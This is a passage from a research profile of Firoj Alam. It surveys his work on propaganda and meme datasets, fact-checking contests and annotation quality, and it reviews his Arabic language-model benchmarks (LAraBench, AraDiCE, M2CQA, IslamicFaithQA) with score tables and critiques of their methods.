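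For MemeLens, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) merged 38 public meme datasets, as CrisisBench had done with datasets of disaster tweets. They organised the data into 20 tasks, including hate, propaganda, sentiment and humour, and trained a single vision-language model on them. They found that fine-tuning on individual datasets can make a model too specialised, and that a model needs training on both text and pictures. Results varied a lot between kinds of task.

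### Running the contests

Among shared tasks, Alam has worked longest on CheckThat!, a yearly set of fact-checking contests at CLEF, a European conference on information retrieval. According to dblp's *Firoj Alam*, he co-wrote its overview every year from 2021 to 2025, as first author in 2025.

The first five editions, up to 2022, followed a fact-checker's steps of picking the claims worth checking, finding evidence and deciding whether the claims are true. The 2022 edition centred on COVID-19. From 2023 the organisers added supporting tasks, such as telling opinion from factual reporting. In 2025, Alam, Struß and colleagues set tasks on subjectivity, checking numerical claims, scientific discussion online and claim normalisation (rewriting a messy post as a plain statement).

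One of the 2022 tasks was to recognise a claim that somebody had already checked. This is often easier than checking it again, but politicians in a debate rarely repeat a claim in full. Shaar, Alam and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* that also using the surrounding debate improved a system's results by more than ten points over the previous best.

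The 950 memes were the dataset for a shared task on propaganda at SemEval in 2021. A follow-up task in 2024 covered four languages, three of which (Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic) were revealed only at the test stage. Its organisers, who included Alam, Hasanain, Nakov and Da San Martino, also grouped the 22 techniques into a hierarchy. The 2024 task drew 153 registrations, and 48 teams submitted results.

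The Arabic contests were smaller. The first, held at the WANLP 2022 workshop on Arabic language processing, covered propaganda techniques in tweets. ArAIEval followed in 2023, with 20 teams working on persuasion techniques and disinformation. In its 2024 edition, 14 teams worked on locating propaganda techniques in text and distinguishing propaganda memes from other memes. In both years, most teams fine-tuned models such as AraBERT, an Arabic model that is small by current standards. Alam was an organiser in 2023 and also competed with Yunze Xiao. They tried both fine-tuned models and GPT-4, and finished ninth in one subtask and tenth in the other.

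In 2025 he also helped run two contests on detecting AI-written text. In one, the best entries scored above 0.98 F1 on student essays in English and Arabic. In the other, several entries exceeded 99% accuracy, though every type of text and every language model in the test also appeared in the training data.

The largest contest on Alam's list, SemEval's 2026 task on online polarisation, covered 22 languages and received final submissions from 67 teams. He was one of more than 30 organisers.

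### When annotators agree and are wrong

All of these datasets and contests use the annotators' final labels as the right answers, and the usual evidence for the labels is that the annotators agreed on them. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) questioned that evidence in *Annotating the Annotators*. Alam, Hasanain, Nakov and Da San Martino co-wrote the paper, which was partly a criticism of their own methods.

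Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong, because agreement only measures whether they apply the same rule. For example, if two annotators both believed that any insult counts as a smear, they could label 100 memes identically and get a perfect kappa, but mislabel every meme that should be labeled "name-calling".

Bassi and colleagues had an expert supervise annotators throughout a campaign to label the 22 techniques in memes, which let them count actual errors and sort them by type. They found that agreement alone did not adequately measure whether labels were correct. The expert's feedback worked better on some types of error than on others, which suggests that the errors have different causes and that repeating the guidelines won't fix them all.

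The earlier projects differed in how well they could catch a mistake that all the annotators made. In the 2021 meme study, annotators usually disagreed because one of them had overlooked a technique. The group discussed every meme, so it could still notice a technique that all three had overlooked. For the COVID-19 tweets, the team discussed only the cases where annotators disagreed, so a mistake that all three made would have gone into the dataset.

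Bassi and colleagues recommend that experts oversee labelling, with regular quality audits. Because experts are expensive, the team also proposes a probabilistic model for deciding when the expert should step in. Both proposals depend on the expert being right. That is a fair assumption for a propaganda technique with a clear definition, like transfer, but it is harder to make when the question is whether a tweet about Boris Johnson is harmful to society.

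## Evaluation of language models in Arabic and his present role, from 2022

In 2022 Alam worked with Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and Hassan Sajjad on what BERT and similar models learn internally. In one study they grouped words that BERT represents with similar numbers and had people work out what each group had in common. In another, listed on the ACL Anthology's *Firoj Alam* page, they found that putting such numbers on a common scale brought out useful information about the words. Dalvi and Durrani then worked with him on the more practical question of how well large language models handle Arabic.

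### LAraBench

In *LAraBench*, Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues (2023) tested models on 33 tasks using 61 public datasets. Alam was the last of the 17 authors and the contact author. For text, they mainly used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model BLOOMZ. They tested the models zero-shot (with no worked examples in the instructions), and also tested GPT-4 with three examples chosen to resemble the test item but differ from each other. They compared the results with those of the best published specialised model for each task.

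The table gives some of the scores in per cent. The measure is accuracy or a form of F1, depending on the task.

| Task | Random guess | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, three examples | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into their parts | 27.2 | 25.2 | 92.7 | 99.0 |
| Finding names (ANERcorp) | 0.8 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 88.6 |
| Sentiment (ArSAS) | 22.2 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 75.8 |
| Propaganda techniques in tweets | 13.9 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 64.9 |
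| Whether a COVID-19 tweet looks false | 58.2 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33.2 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 71.3 |
| Answering questions (ARCD) | 8.5 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 61.3 |

Specialised models scored higher on most tasks, especially grammar, but GPT-4 scored higher on most tests of meaning and question answering. Some of GPT-4's failures were probably caused by the answer format, since it scored below chance at splitting words until it was given three examples of the expected answer.

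The COVID-19 tweets came from the dataset that Alam's team had labelled using seven questions. Abdelali and colleagues attributed GPT-4's poor score to the reasoning and background knowledge the task needs. The labels may also have contributed, because they record annotators' impressions, and a specialised model can learn the annotators' habits from thousands of examples.

Dialects were a particular problem in speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 26% on broadcasts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The rate was 56% on Egyptian broadcasts and 89% on Moroccan ones. A Google model and a system built specially for Arabic made fewer errors, but they also did worst on Moroccan.

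These results cover models from 2023 and are of little use for judging current ones. The comparison was still cited in 2025, when the survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* credited LAraBench with pioneering the systematic testing of large language models in Arabic.

### Dialects and local knowledge

The quickest way to test a model in Arabic is to translate an English test, and LAraBench included some translated data. But translation doesn't change a test's subject matter. A translated American exam may include questions about the US Senate, but it won't cover what people in Doha eat when they break the Ramadan fast.

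Translation into Modern Standard Arabic also leaves out the dialects people speak. *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM* that Alam co-wrote, gives an example. The Tunisian word *ynajjim* means "he can", but in Egypt nearly the same word, *yenaggim*, means "he is practising astrology", and people use it to mock someone who is making things up.

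AraDiCE, which Basel Mousi, Alam and others published in 2025, was one attempt to cover both gaps. It has 45,000 examples in Egyptian, Syrian and Gulf Arabic, plus a separate set of questions about local culture. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a rival benchmark, calls it the most comprehensive attempt but criticises its method because most of the dialect examples are machine translations that people then corrected. An example can therefore sound like the dialect but be about a place where it isn't spoken.

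MultiNativQA began with queries from native speakers and has about 64,000 question-answer pairs in seven languages. Using such queries is a better way to find out what people in a place want to know, but it makes scores harder to compare between languages because each language has its own questions.

An outside group has since checked part of AraDiCE. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, reviewed 14 datasets for QIMMA, a ranking of Arabic models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two language models scored every question in the text datasets against ten criteria, and native speakers reviewed the questions that scored badly or that the two models disagreed on. The reviewers discarded 436 questions from ArabicMMLU, a large exam-based test, but none of the 180 in AraDiCE's cultural set.

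That is a good result, but it covers only a small part of the benchmark. QIMMA left out the 45,000 dialect examples, where translation errors are more likely. The 180 questions are also too few to separate good models. The top scorer, Yehia-7B, got 81.7% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B got 77.2%, a difference of eight questions. ALLaM-7B, a Saudi model, scored 78.9% here but 35.8% on ArabCulture, another cultural test in the same ranking, so the two tests clearly don't measure the same "cultural knowledge".

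AlQadi and colleagues also comment on BALSAM, a 78-task platform that Alam and Nakov co-wrote with a large group. Its test questions are private so that models can't be trained on them. However, only about half its content is originally Arabic, and AlQadi and colleagues found no quality check on it.

Hunzalah Hassan Bhatti and Alam (2026) translated multiple-choice questions from Modern Standard Arabic into English and several Arabic dialects, then removed the options so that models had to write their own answers. Models did worse in the dialects. Models built for Arabic did well on the multiple-choice questions but struggled without the options, which suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate their ability.

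### M2CQA: false statements about pictures

A model can also answer a question correctly without understanding the picture. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) introduces M2CQA, a dataset built to detect this. It has 9,990 items, each with a picture, one true statement and two false but plausible ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement calls it a ceremonial sword for dances and the other calls it a hunting knife.

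The team collected openly licensed pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, using image searches tailored to each country. GPT-4.1 wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The team threw out any question that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without the picture, and GPT-4.1 turned the remaining options into statements. Machine translation then produced versions in Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian and Levantine.

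The model judges each statement separately as true or false. The team's measure, the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR), is

CFHR = (A − B) / A

where A is the share of pictures whose true statement the model accepts, and B is the share where it also rejects both false ones. Suppose a model sees 100 pictures and accepts 90 of the true statements. For 72 of those 90 it also rejects both false statements. Its CFHR is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20%. A second model accepts only 50 true statements and gets everything right on 45 of them. Its CFHR is 10%, which looks better, but it has missed half the pictures. Mousi and colleagues warn against reading the rate alone for this reason.

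The table gives the CFHR when models answered only "true" or "false", with the share of true statements they accepted in brackets. A lower CFHR is better.

| Model | English | Modern Standard Arabic | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% (93%) | 14% (88%) | 17% (88%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19% (94%) | 30% (93%) | 32% (93%) |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12% (94%) | 14% (74%) | 15% (71%) |
| AIN | 14% (93%) | 55% (95%) | 79% (97%) |

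Every model did worse in Arabic, and worst in the dialects. Of the two models with extra training in Arabic, AIN accepted 62% of the false statements in the dialects as true. The other, Fanar-Oryx, from QCRI's own Fanar platform, accepted few false statements in the dialects, partly because it rejected statements too readily, including 29% of the true ones.

Some of the drop may come from the translations, since no native speaker wrote the dialect statements. The labels are also open to doubt. Annotators checked 15% of the items and agreed in about 78% of cases on whether the picture supported a statement, which makes it hard to read much into an error rate of 10%.

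The team also tried instructing the models to justify each answer after giving it. This lowered the CFHR in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language variety, and left the other unchanged. The models answered before writing their justifications, so the request for a justification must have changed how they answered.

The effect of asking models to reason before answering varied by model, although the abstract describes a consistent increase in hallucination. Fanar-Oryx's hallucination rate rose from 15% to 39% in the dialects, but Gemma's fell in English and in both kinds of Arabic, from 32% to 24% in the dialects.

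Mousi and colleagues suggest that reasoning before answering leads a model to add its own conditions. In their example, the statement is that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a biryani. Qwen identified the star anise but rejected the statement on the grounds that the spice was more typical of South and East Asia. The objection is fair, since the statement is badly written, but Qwen still rejected a true statement, and the CFHR doesn't count such rejections.

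### IslamicFaithQA: inventing an answer or declining to give one

Multiple-choice tests also give a model no way to decline a question it can't answer. This matters for religious questions, where a confident but invented answer could mislead someone about how to pray or divide an estate. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) introduces IslamicFaithQA, a benchmark that measures whether models invent answers or decline to respond.

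They took questions from existing datasets and, where a dataset recorded difficulty, kept only the hardest. GPT-4.1 rewrote them as 3,810 short questions in Arabic and English, each with one short correct answer. Inheritance law is the largest topic, at 26%. GPT-4.1 also graded the models' answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

These are some of the results in Arabic, before any retrieval. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

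| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 69% |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 74.0% | 13.0% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 47% |

ALLaM and Fanar-2 are only 5.5 points apart on correct answers, the score that Bhatia and colleagues use for their main ranking. But ALLaM gave a wrong answer more than half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for Fanar-2. The difference in wrong answers matters far more to someone asking a religious question.

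The team then let models look things up. In standard retrieval, a program finds the five verses of the Qur'an most similar to the question and adds them to the instructions. In the "agentic" version, the model runs its own searches and reads particular verses before answering. The team asked a small Qwen model when the time for the dawn prayer begins. With standard retrieval it confused dawn with sunrise, but with the agentic version it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited a verse.

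Fanar-2 is the clearest test of retrieval, because the other models in the comparison had extra training first. Its average over the two languages rose from 48.7% to 51.5% with standard retrieval and to 57.3% with the agentic version. The gain from standard retrieval could be due to chance, because two tables in the paper differ by a similar amount on Fanar-2's Arabic score without retrieval, giving 48.2% and 50.4%.

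In the paper, the small Qwen model's score rose from 21.9% to 48.9%. Training accounts for about 9 points of that gain, standard retrieval for 8 and agentic retrieval for 10. The agentic version took 3.45 seconds per question instead of 0.52.

It is less clear that retrieval reduced invented answers. Bhatia and colleagues list 36 questions that the agentic version got right after standard retrieval had failed. The model had previously given no answer to 24 of them and a wrong answer to 12. Calculating the net effect would also require the questions where it went from a right answer to a wrong one, or from no answer to a wrong one.

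The grading is imperfect too. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with human graders 79% of the time, and the humans agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.51). The team tried to use only questions with a single answer, because schools of Islamic law differ on many points, but some open questions remained. For one, about the main objective of training oneself to love doing good, the required answer was "happiness", and a model that answered with better character and rewards for good deeds was marked wrong.

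### His post, Fanar and Bangla

Alam has been a senior scientist in QCRI's social computing division since 2024. Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists his current research areas as the testing of large language models and their fit with local cultures, fact-checking, disinformation, propaganda that combines text and images, and the detection of AI-generated content.

He also co-wrote, with many others, the report on Fanar, QCRI's Arabic-centred AI platform, so his institute both builds models and writes tests for them. In QIMMA, an outside comparison, an older Fanar model, Fanar-1-9B, averages 56.8%, slightly below the best model of similar size, Jais-2-8B, at 57.9%.

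Alam's clearest link to the Fanar platform is the paper he co-wrote on Fanar-Sadiq, its system for Islamic questions. The system sends each question to a suitable program. Requests for a verse go to an exact lookup, and questions about inheritance or zakat (the religious tax) go to a calculator with fixed rules, so the system doesn't rely on a language model for quotation or arithmetic. It was accessed more than 1.9 million times in under a year.

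He has returned to Bangla, the language he began with in Dhaka. BanglaMultiHate (2026), his work with Md Arid Hasan and others, labels hate speech by type, severity and target. Fine-tuned large language models only matched BanglaBERT, a smaller model trained on Bangla. He also helped run a 2026 contest in translating between Arabic and five other languages. The winning scores for Bangla were the lowest of the five in both directions, although it had about as much training data as the others.

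The *Firoj Alam* page lists how many papers he has written with each co-author. Shammur Absar Chowdhury, his fellow doctoral researcher in Trento, comes first with 21, and the two are again working on speech, this time for models that can listen and reply. Preslav Nakov has 20, Giovanni Da San Martino 17 and Maram Hasanain 16. The count excludes the CLEF papers on fact-checking, so it understates the work with Nakov and Da San Martino. It understates the disaster research even more, with one paper for Muhammad Imran and none for Ferda Ofli, because most of that work appeared elsewhere.

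### Teaching people to spot manipulation

In recent papers, Alam and his co-authors also take positions on what to do about misinformation. He has put his name to these positions, but they are not necessarily the ones he would stress himself.

The 2025 article on the Arab world argues that detection software won't be enough, because there are too many combinations of dialect, medium and subject for anyone to label enough data. It also warns about "data voids", topics on which a search finds almost nothing reliable, where whoever publishes first can fill the gap with falsehoods. It proposes that fact-checkers and credible news sources link to one another in advance, which would raise their search rankings when a crisis comes. The evidence for this comes partly from simulations on a simplified model of the web.

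The article also calls for more people to correct false posts by others. In surveys in Britain and Arab countries, people overestimated how much a correction would harm a relationship. The article proposes telling people this and presenting correction as a service to the community, which it suggests would appeal particularly to Arab societies. But it also reports that the misperceptions were largely similar in both populations, so it gives little evidence that Arab countries need a special approach.

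Alam, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *CritiSense* for teaching people about manipulation tactics before they encounter them. False stories change quickly and classifiers go out of date, but tactics such as loaded language recur. Other researchers have found that short games and videos help people recognise such tactics, though most studies tested participants immediately afterwards.

CritiSense is a free phone app with lessons and quizzes in nine languages, including Arabic and Bangla. In one exercise, users practise making disinformation in a simulated "Fake News Factory". The app can also analyse posts that users submit, but its image classifiers are weak. Their average F1 scores were 0.55 for propaganda in Arabic memes and 0.51 for hate in English ones, while guessing between two categories would score around 0.5. The team knew of stronger models, including its own MemeLens, but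 wanted ones that run on cheap servers.

In a survey of 93 first-time users, 90.1% found the app easy to use and 83.9% were satisfied, but on a standard measure of whether they would recommend it, critics outnumbered enthusiasts by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the users were aged 18 to 24 and had or were studying for a bachelor's degree. Each received a $14 voucher.

The survey can't show that the app works. Users said they felt more confident judging what they read online, but nobody tested whether they could spot more propaganda than before, or more than people who hadn't used the app. Their confidence could have grown without their skill improving. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure lasting effects or what people share, and plan longer studies that would also look for overconfidence and blanket distrust.
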